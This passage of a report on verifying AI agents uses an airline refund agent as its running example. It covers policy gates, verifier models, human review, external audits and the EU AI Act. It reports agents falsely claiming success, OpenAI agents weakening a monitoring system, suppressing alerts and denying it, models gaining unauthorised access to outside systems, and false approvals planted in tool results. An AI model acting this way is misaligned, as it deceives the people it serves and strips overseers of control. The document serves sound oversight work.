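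Approving commands one at a time still works for properties visible in the call. An approver can see that a refund is going to an unknown account or that an amount is far too high. The approval also records that a particular person accepted a particular refund, as property 3 requires, provided the software asks again if the arguments change. For property 2, the prompt would have to show the recorded fare next to the refund amount.

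When the airline can state a prohibition exactly, a fixed rule is more reliable than a person or a classifier. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier treats this as a limit, but the limit can be lost if the software drops that message while shortening a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that always denies the action.

Despite the August results, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves during sensitive operations, including high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). At an airline, these operations might include changes to the refund software or a mass cancellation after a storm. They should be rare enough for staff to open the booking records and check what the agent is about to do.

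## A second model that reads the conversation

Staff cannot study every routine cancellation that closely. Fixed rules can check them all, but only if code can test the facts, and some facts exist only in what people wrote. Suppose a passenger replies, "OK, but only if I get the full amount back." Code that looks for "OK" would find consent and miss the condition. Code would also struggle to judge whether "my knee surgery got moved" is a reason the insurance covers, or whether the agent's summary of the booking left out a fee. A second language model can read all of these and give a verdict.

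Anthropic's auto mode classifier is a second model that reads the conversation, but it doesn't receive tool results. The verifier in *PolicyGuard* reads the same conversation as the agent, including the result of each lookup.

### A checklist for every tool

Kang, Yu and Hwang, who built PolicyGuard, had GPT-5.4 write a checklist for each tool that changes data. Some items depend on a lookup, such as whether the payment method is in the passenger's profile. Others depend on the conversation, such as whether the passenger said yes after seeing the full details. A model then corrected each checklist by comparing it with the policy.

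Kang and colleagues also audited the checklists by hand. Of the 43 requirements they counted in the airline policy, the checklists covered 34 exactly and 8 partly. The checklists omitted the ban on changing cabins after any segment has been flown, and listed one free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. The verifier therefore also receives the full policy, with an instruction to treat it as the authority.

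If the agent tries to cancel JK9O19 too early, the check might go like this:

1. Software holds the call and sends it to the verifier with the checklist, the policy and the conversation.
2. The verifier marks each item. The lookup shows no flown segment and a booking made 21 hours ago, so both of those items are met. The passenger has asked about cancelling but hasn't agreed to it, so the confirmation item is not met.
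3. The verifier decides whether the policy really requires the unmet item in this case. Here it does, so the verifier blocks the call and tells the agent to list the details and ask for a yes.
4. The agent asks the passenger, then tries again.

Kang and colleagues tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, using the same model as agent and verifier. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all four trials, without and then with PolicyGuard:

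| Model | All tasks | 24 tasks that call for a refusal | 26 tasks that call for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

Nearly all of the gain came from refusals, and it did not carry over to the retail and telecom desks, where the overall rate rose by only about one percentage point. In telecom, 88 of the 114 tasks call for a refusal, and GPT-5.4 got only 9 of those right every time, even with the verifier.

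A separate verifier did somewhat better than self-review. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it solved 50% of the airline tasks every time, compared with 58% with the separate verifier, a difference of four tasks.

The verifier's mistakes show that consent can be hard to judge even with the whole conversation. In one task, the passenger wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", but Gemini blocked the call because the reply was longer than the single word "yes". The agent solved this task in all four trials without the verifier, but only once with it. In another case, Sonnet approved a payment because the agent claimed a gift card covered it, and the booking system then refused it for lack of funds.

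The verifier is instructed to trust tool results over the passenger's claims. This helps when a passenger invents a supervisor's approval. In that case, GPT-5.4 handled 87.5% of the refusal tasks correctly every time with the verifier, compared with 75% without it. But booking notes are part of tool results, so the instruction doesn't protect against a false approval planted in a note. When Kang and colleagues planted such approvals in tool results, changes went through in 2 of 96 runs with the verifier, compared with 11 of 96 without it. The planted text doesn't seem to have caused the changes in those 2 runs, but the test used only one wording of the attack.

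### The same call after two conversations

Kang and colleagues also prove a limit on checkers that see only the proposed call. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. The checker gives a score between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between that score and the truth (1 if the call complies, 0 if not). The smallest average error it can achieve is:

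E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the history. The second is the extra error from not reading it. Suppose two equally likely conversations both end in `cancel_reservation(JK9O19)`, and the passenger agreed in one and refused in the other. Then p is either 1 or 0, so the first term is zero and the second is ¼. Without the history, the best score a checker can give is 0.5 for both. If it has to answer yes or no, it will be wrong half the time, however much computing it uses.

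Most passengers who reach this step have probably agreed, which makes the problem easier to overlook. If 50 of 1,000 requests lack a confirmation, a checker that approves all 1,000 is wrong only 5% of the time, but its miss rate is 100%.

Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 airline requirements as dependent on the history. Ten of those 29 need only an earlier lookup, which ordinary code such as the NOMOS gate can also read. The theorem therefore supports giving a checker the history, whether the checker is a model or code.

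PolicyGuard depends heavily on the conversation. Kang and colleagues tested a version without checklists, and when they removed the messages between passenger and agent, success on tasks that call for a change fell from 26% of runs to zero.

### What the extra reading costs

Yu and colleagues, who built NOMOS, wrote their own version of a PolicyGuard-style verifier and compared it with their gate on the airline desk. The average run took 37.1 seconds with the verifier, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the gate, and 250 runs needed 347 verifier calls. The two checkers did not differ significantly in the number of tasks solved.

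The choice of verifier model made a larger difference. The share of tasks solved in all five trials was 38% with the verifier, 32% with the gate, and 16% when a local model was the verifier. The loss was smaller when Kang and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.4 verifier with GPT-5.4-mini. The share solved in all four trials fell from 58% to 52%, and the typical delay per passed check fell from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds.

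The verifier's cost hardly matters, since 200 runs with GPT-5.4 cost $13.08 with it and $10.83 without it. An airline would have more reason to worry about a supplier retiring the verifier model, because the airline would then have to measure the replacement's error rates.

### Stepping in before an irreversible action

PolicyGuard checks a call against a written policy, but an agent can also fail because it overlooked a document or skipped a step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a second model can find such a mistake and correct it with a single action. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock.

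The simulation is deterministic, so software can restore the exact state before any step. To score a proposed correction, it restores that state, carries out the new action in place of the agent's own, and lets the same agent continue. It does this five times. It also repeats the agent's original action five times from the same point, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway. The score is the difference:

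repair = (successes with the new action − successes with the original action) / 5

In one run, the agent paid the compensation but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models tested replaced the email. With seven of the replacements, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with once with the original email, for a score of +80 percentage points. With the other two, it succeeded four times. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes with the original refund, for a score of −60.

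On 62 failures that agents made repeatedly, the 13 models averaged between +32.3 and +51.3 after reading the whole run. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

Canale and Soulis then had five models supervise the runs as they happened. The supervisor checked each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was finished before it went through. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. It did not know whether a run would fail, and the runs included 25 successful ones.

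| Model | Repair after the run | Repair during the run | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so the main difficulty was choosing the right action and moment. GPT-6.1 Sol was good at explaining failures afterwards but had the lowest score during the run, and it is the only model with a significant gap between the two. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake later, after the supervisor had used its one intervention.

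All the failures came from three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successes came from a stronger one, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent's style rather than the mistake. Canale and Soulis tested this by adding more successes by the weaker agents. Supervisors interrupted those less often than the stronger agent's successes (8% against 18%), which makes that explanation unlikely. However, all 62 failures come from one simulated company, and one small model produced 41 of them.

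An airline choosing a model to supervise refunds should test it on live decisions, because a model that explains past failures well may not be good at preventing new ones.

### Which steps to verify

Checking every step of a workflow with a second model can be slow and expensive. Ro and colleagues, whose system Sherlock decides where to place verifiers, found that a single verifier multiplied the cost of a step by up to 53 and its running time by up to 29. In these extreme cases, the verifier used several model calls or a much larger model.

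To find the steps that most need checking, Sherlock inserted faults into workflows. It changed a step's instructions, removed some of the earlier context or replaced the step's output with a wrong one, then ran the rest of the workflow and measured how much worse the final result became. Across more than 100 workflows, faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came next, since a misunderstood request affects every later step. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most sensitive. Sherlock assigns verifiers in that order until it reaches the budget.

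Sherlock also picks a suitable kind of verifier for each step. With Sherlock, accuracy rose by 18.3% on average compared with no verification. To save time, the workflow continues while a verifier runs, and goes back if the verifier changes the result. This cut the time to a fully verified result by up to 48.7%.

Ro and colleagues used small, older models on question answering, mathematics and programming, tasks with no irreversible steps partway through. The airline's workflow has such steps, so it would need a verdict before it cancels the booking and another before it pays the refund. Sherlock's ordering still supports checking the first step, where the model reads the reservation number and the passenger's reason.

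### Several models with the same mistake

Taking the majority view of three models is a good way for an airline to catch more errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

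Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on models that judge which of two responses is better. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges n and the average correlation ρ between their errors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of examples. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

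As a rough illustration for refunds, suppose two verifiers each miss 10% of violations. If their errors were independent, 1% of violations would get past both, compared with about 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a cheaper kind of judge.

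A judge may also favour models from its own family, which would matter for PolicyGuard because Kang and colleagues paired each agent with the same model. This favouritism is hard to measure because a family's answers may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the Gemma judge's preference for its own family was 3.8 percentage points stronger than the other judges' preference for that family. Llama's was 2.6 points stronger and Qwen's was 2.8 points weaker. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations. However, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that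 it would have given itself. Shared mistakes therefore seem a bigger concern for the airline than favouritism.

### "Your refund has been processed"

Some agents tell customers that a task is done when it isn't. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by eight model families. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, the agent's last message claimed success although the database did not match the required result.

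Advani asked five models to judge which of these reports were false. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge finds a random false report more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task description did not help, and they tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success. If staff could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs, the best judge would find 13% of the false reports. A simple classifier trained on word patterns would find 72%, but half of its warnings would be wrong. It also did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks.

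The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and newer models may do better. But a stronger model cannot find a missing refund in a transcript that contains no sign of it, and a successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) makes the same point with a judge that read only τ-bench transcripts and did no better than chance.

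### Better evidence for the judge

Airlines can reduce these problems by choosing a verifier whose errors differ from the agent's. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model gave correct answers in 66.5% of cases where the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority. An auditor from the same family raised this to 74.0%, and one from another family did better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue tested. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But on the same examples, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so more varied errors don't make up for a large loss of accuracy in the added models.

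Hiding the agent's explanations removes one source of deception. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes 800 runs of web tasks in which only the agent's stated reasoning was rewritten. The rewrites raised the rate at which judges accepted failed runs by up to 90%. However, hiding explanations doesn't supply missing facts. When Advani removed the agent's closing message, the best judge's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64.

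Access to the real system seems to help more. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges that could use tools to inspect the environment had an average F1 score 0.13 higher than judges that only read the transcript. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a verifier that ran its own checks was more accurate than the best ordinary model judge on 445 runs of command-line tasks.

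Sometimes the inspection doesn't need a model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the exact state of desktop applications agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses code to reconstruct what changed in the shopping cart and a model judge only for what can't be determined from the records, such as the meaning of a message to the customer.

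The airline could do the same. Code would confirm that the cancellation and refund exist and that the amount matches the booking, and the model would read the passenger's reply. No database records whether "OK, but only if I get the full amount back" is consent to a partial refund, so the model's most useful verdict on that reply is a block that makes the agent state the amount and ask again.

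## People reviewing finished work and outside audits

Some checks happen only after the work is finished, as when developers inspect the file edits that Claude Code has made. An airline could let its agent pay small refunds immediately and have staff review them in the evening. These reviewers see the result as well as the request, and no passenger is waiting for their approval. But they still have to notice problems, and research from 2026 suggests that people often don't, even with time and plenty of information.

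### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each produced six short Python functions with the help of a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first drafts so that each person received two correct functions, two that visibly failed, and two with a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic tests did not detect. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting each function, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

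People readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high for the functions that still had defects as for the ones they had fixed. If an airline asked its reviewers to escalate only the refunds they felt unsure about, they would probably fail to escalate most of the bad ones.

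The miss rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a function that ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Only one of 12 fixed a function that merged back-to-back classes in the same room when it should have merged only overlapping ones. The 61% is an average over six particular defects, so it would be a poor estimate for reviewers of airline refunds.

### Tests that could not reveal the defect

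In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code beyond the compulsory tests, but much of that checking could not have exposed the mistake.

For example, the function that ignored refunds treated them like cancelled charges and left them out of the total. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, but it would miss the defect because the function returns the right total in that case. A test with a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and the function returns 40.

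Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. The 43 defects that people failed to fix break down as follows:

| Where the review stopped | Defects |
|---|---|
| The compulsory tests only | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| A test aimed at some other plausible mistake | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, but the person didn't realise it | 5 |
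| The person recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

A test is evidence for a property only if its result would be different when the property is false. Someone therefore has to work out what could be wrong before choosing the test. A person who asks the agent to review its own code leaves that reasoning to the agent that made the mistake. One participant who found a defect had noticed that the requirements mentioned mixed upper and lower case but the supplied example didn't include it, and had tested that case.

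The same problem arises with refunds. A supervisor might open 50 closed cases and confirm that each contains an entry saying "refund succeeded". But the entry would be there even if the passenger had taken the flight. To find refunds wrongly given to passengers who flew, the supervisor would have to compare the tickets with the airport's boarding records.

People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and a larger share of that time not typing. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

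Feedback seemed to help. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their functions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They got better at recognising the defects they came across, but didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence ratings remained as uninformative as before.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If the effect is real, an airline that plants faulty refunds to keep its reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

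One participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and people responsible for real money might do better. They would also see far more correct cases between faulty ones.

### A clearer display of the agent's steps

Reviewers might find more mistakes if the software presented the agent's work better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

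In the first study, participants used the existing display while the agent ran errands for them. One errand was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another errand, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

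The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may account for part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process. An airline's log could easily mislead reviewers in the same way, since "fetched booking, compared with policy, refunded" looks reasonable even if the agent read the wrong line of the booking.

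For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. The counts in the second row follow from the published averages:

| | Old display | New display |
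|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they missed just as many errors and were more confident when they missed them. Accuracy rose slightly, only because participants accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the old display. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance.

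Part of the extra confidence may come from the green check marks beside completed requirements. The researchers added these by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the log still got a check mark. An airline's review screen would have the same weakness if the agent supplied the check mark next to "passenger eligible". The check mark would be more useful if it came from the booking system.

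### Standards that people set as they go

Participants also decided what counted as a good answer, which no other checker could have done for them. Three people noticed that the aquarium charges different prices on different days, and each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. For another Seattle museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state.

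Some participants changed their standards after seeing what the agent had found. Several added dishes to an order once they saw the menu. One asked for a comparison of several restaurants after the first restaurant's website caused trouble. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided five was probably good enough.

A policy engine could not have applied these standards, because nobody had them when the task began. The same difficulty affects the airline's property 8, that the outcome is what the passenger wanted. A passenger who asks to cancel may prefer to change the flight after learning that the refund is only $60. The rules permit the cancellation and the request is clear, so neither a gate nor a second model would detect a problem. The airline would have to show the passenger the amount and the alternative before cancelling. Staff who review the case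 that evening can no longer find out what the passenger would have chosen.

Changing standards also make a reviewer's miss rate harder to determine. The original request was for all the recipes, so the person who accepted five missed an error by that standard, but made a reasonable choice by their own.

Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had ignored and what it had failed to find. A list of actions leaves this out. If the airline's agent refuses a cancellation without checking whether the airline has already cancelled the flight, every entry in the log can be accurate, and the reviewer would have to notice that the check is missing.

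### An audit of Anthropic's risk report

Auditors have to judge a whole system, often from documents written by the company that runs it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. Its section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, breaks the argument into separate claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The report rates the overall risk as "low". The previous report rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

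*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples that the public version leaves out, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but could not confirm that the report described the evidence correctly because they didn't have access to the underlying logs and test results.

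Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reason determines how long the conclusion will hold. A model that can't carry out complicated sabotage is fairly safe whatever its aims are, but its successor may be able to. Similarly, if an airline's agent has never paid a large fraudulent refund only because it has no access to large refunds, its record is weak evidence of what would happen if the airline raised the limit.

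Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Rerunning the supplied example in the programming study has the same weakness, because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the test would probably have given it even if something were wrong.

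The examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. Anthropic did not redact the review or prevent its publication, though it could have done either, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions.

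### What more access changed

On November 5, METR published two further assessments, based on much more evidence, of the use of AI to speed up AI research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the auditors again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but they considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This finding is more useful than general agreement that risk is low because it gives the company something specific to answer.

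However, outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thinks they were the right decision.

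Under the terms of these assessments, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they must trust METR's account of what the missing evidence shows. Even with access to that evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain how to interpret it.

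"Reviewed by METR" can describe reviews based on quite different material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, Anthropic also shared a private document with an internal review and some of its own monitoring results. An airline that advertises an outside audit of its refund agent should likewise disclose whether the auditors had the payment records or only a report about them.

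METR also depends on the companies it reviews. Scripps News reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, which it also uses for its own research. Since a company can withdraw that access, METR has some reason to stay on good terms with it, though an auditor paid by the airline would have a stronger reason.

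### Records written by the party under audit

An auditor who cannot watch a system at work has to rely on its records, and an agent's own account of what it did is a poor record. In October 2026, OpenAI discovered that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system while working on coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One of them later falsely denied doing so. OpenAI says that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. It does not yet have a "satisfying explanation", and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

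Anyone who relied on the false statement would have concluded that the monitor was still in place, so it makes little difference to an auditor whether the statement was a deception or a mistake. Looking for alerts might not have helped either, because the other agent had suppressed some, and an absence of alerts can mean either that there were no problems or that the alerts were switched off. Comparing the code before and after the agent's work provides better evidence, provided that the agent cannot alter the saved copies.

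The public account of these incidents is OpenAI's report on itself. It is fairly believable because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but it doesn't show how many similar incidents went unnoticed.

Reviewers can miss incidents even when logs are accurate if they don't search all the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

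Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the first search, though Claude may share some blind spots with the related models whose transcripts it reviewed. The fourth incident had been in the logs for months and was found because someone outside the company was about to receive them.

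A log may also fail to show that a check was not running. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Similarly, if an airline's verifier stopped receiving refunds to check, the monthly count of blocked refunds would fall to zero, and the airline might mistake this for an improvement.

An airline's auditors would do better to start from records the agent cannot write. If they randomly sampled refunds from the payment company's statement and looked for each one's approval, they could find refunds that never appeared in the workflow's log. Boarding records could show whether a passenger had flown, and calling a few passengers could show whether they had agreed to the cancellation. These sources can also be wrong, but a mistake by the agent would not normally affect them.

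### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An airline's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but a system the airline used to evaluate its staff would be.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in 2026, delays these duties. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, they apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, they apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

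Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk and monitor it once it is in use. The article does not require anyone outside the company to keep or search the logs. Other articles require companies to keep logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, those from the January incident might have been gone by August.

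Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Awareness alone seems to help little. Participants in the programming study knew that the tests covered only basic functionality but still missed 61% of the silent defects. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, so a company might try to comply with training courses and a stop button without measuring how many planted errors its reviewers find. The word "effectively" arguably requires more, but courts and regulators have not settled how much.

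For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps, but less than one might expect, because a defect that is hard for one person to find is usually hard for the next. If two people like those in the programming study had reviewed each function independently, both would have missed about 41% of the silent defects. At an airline, giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the boarding record, would probably help more than showing both reviewers the same screen.

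## How to judge whether a check can be trusted for a given property

A policy engine can reliably stop unapproved refunds but still be unable to tell whether a passenger agreed to cancel. An airline therefore has to judge each check for the specific property it is meant to establish, and seven questions help with this. The first three come before any measurement, because a low error rate means little if the checker lacks the facts it needs, applies the wrong rule or never receives some of the refunds.

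### Does the checker receive the facts that decide the property?

One way to judge whether a check can be trusted for a property is to try to describe two runs that give the checker exactly the same information, although the property holds in one and fails in the other. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proves that if such a pair exists, no checker with only that information can be right about both runs. If no such pair exists, a correct verdict is always possible in principle, though the theorem doesn't show how to compute it.

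Claude Code's classifier fails this test for job "abc123" because it can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. Comparing the two cases also shows that the classifier needs the result of the lookup.

Some facts are harder to supply to a check. In Huang's example, a phone company's agent must not restore a line once a record has shown that its contract ended, and a gate can enforce this. A stronger rule would forbid restoring any line whose contract has actually ended, whether or not a record shows it. None of Huang's checkers could address that rule, because they had access only to the records. Likewise, a booking record with no flown segment doesn't prove that the passenger has not flown.

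### Does the specification express what the airline meant?

Two people can test this by separately applying the written policy to the same 50 past cases and then discussing every disagreement. Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison between their hand-written airline and retail rules and a model judge, and found disagreements on 77 of 159 calls. They traced 30 to factual errors by the judge and three to gaps in the rules, and could not resolve one. The other 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause. In 24 of these, the question was whether one "yes" covers several announced changes. In the other 19, it was whether the agent had listed the details properly before the "yes", which the rules did not test.

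Someone responsible for the policy has to decide how to interpret it in those 43 cases, and a better model or a faster gate would not remove that need. The sample was chosen to include many suspected violations, so ordinary calls would probably produce fewer disagreements.

Agreement between two programs is a weaker test. Huang's two implementations of 20 telecom rules agreed on all 456 recorded runs, but both were based on the same interpretation of the rules. One rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and the agent never broke it. But in one run the agent checked, told the customer there was plenty of data left, and sold the top-up anyway. An airline rule that requires a lookup before each cancellation but doesn't mention the result would have the same gap.

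### Does every relevant action pass through the check?

Security engineers call this complete mediation. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists it as one of three classical requirements for a reference monitor, which is software that decides on every access to a protected resource. The other two are that nobody can tamper with the monitor and that people can verify how it works.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a useful test in which the experimenters deliberately opened a direct route to a protected action. The action went through even though every signature and permit on the normal route was still correct, so a report on that route would have shown nothing wrong. To run a similar test, an airline could list every login that can move money, including those for staff pages and overnight jobs, and try an unapproved refund through each one on a test system.

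Users can open such a route by accident through their permission settings. If a Claude Code user allows every Python command in advance, those commands skip the classifier. Anthropic now suspends broad rules like this in auto mode, but concedes that its list of such rules will never be complete.

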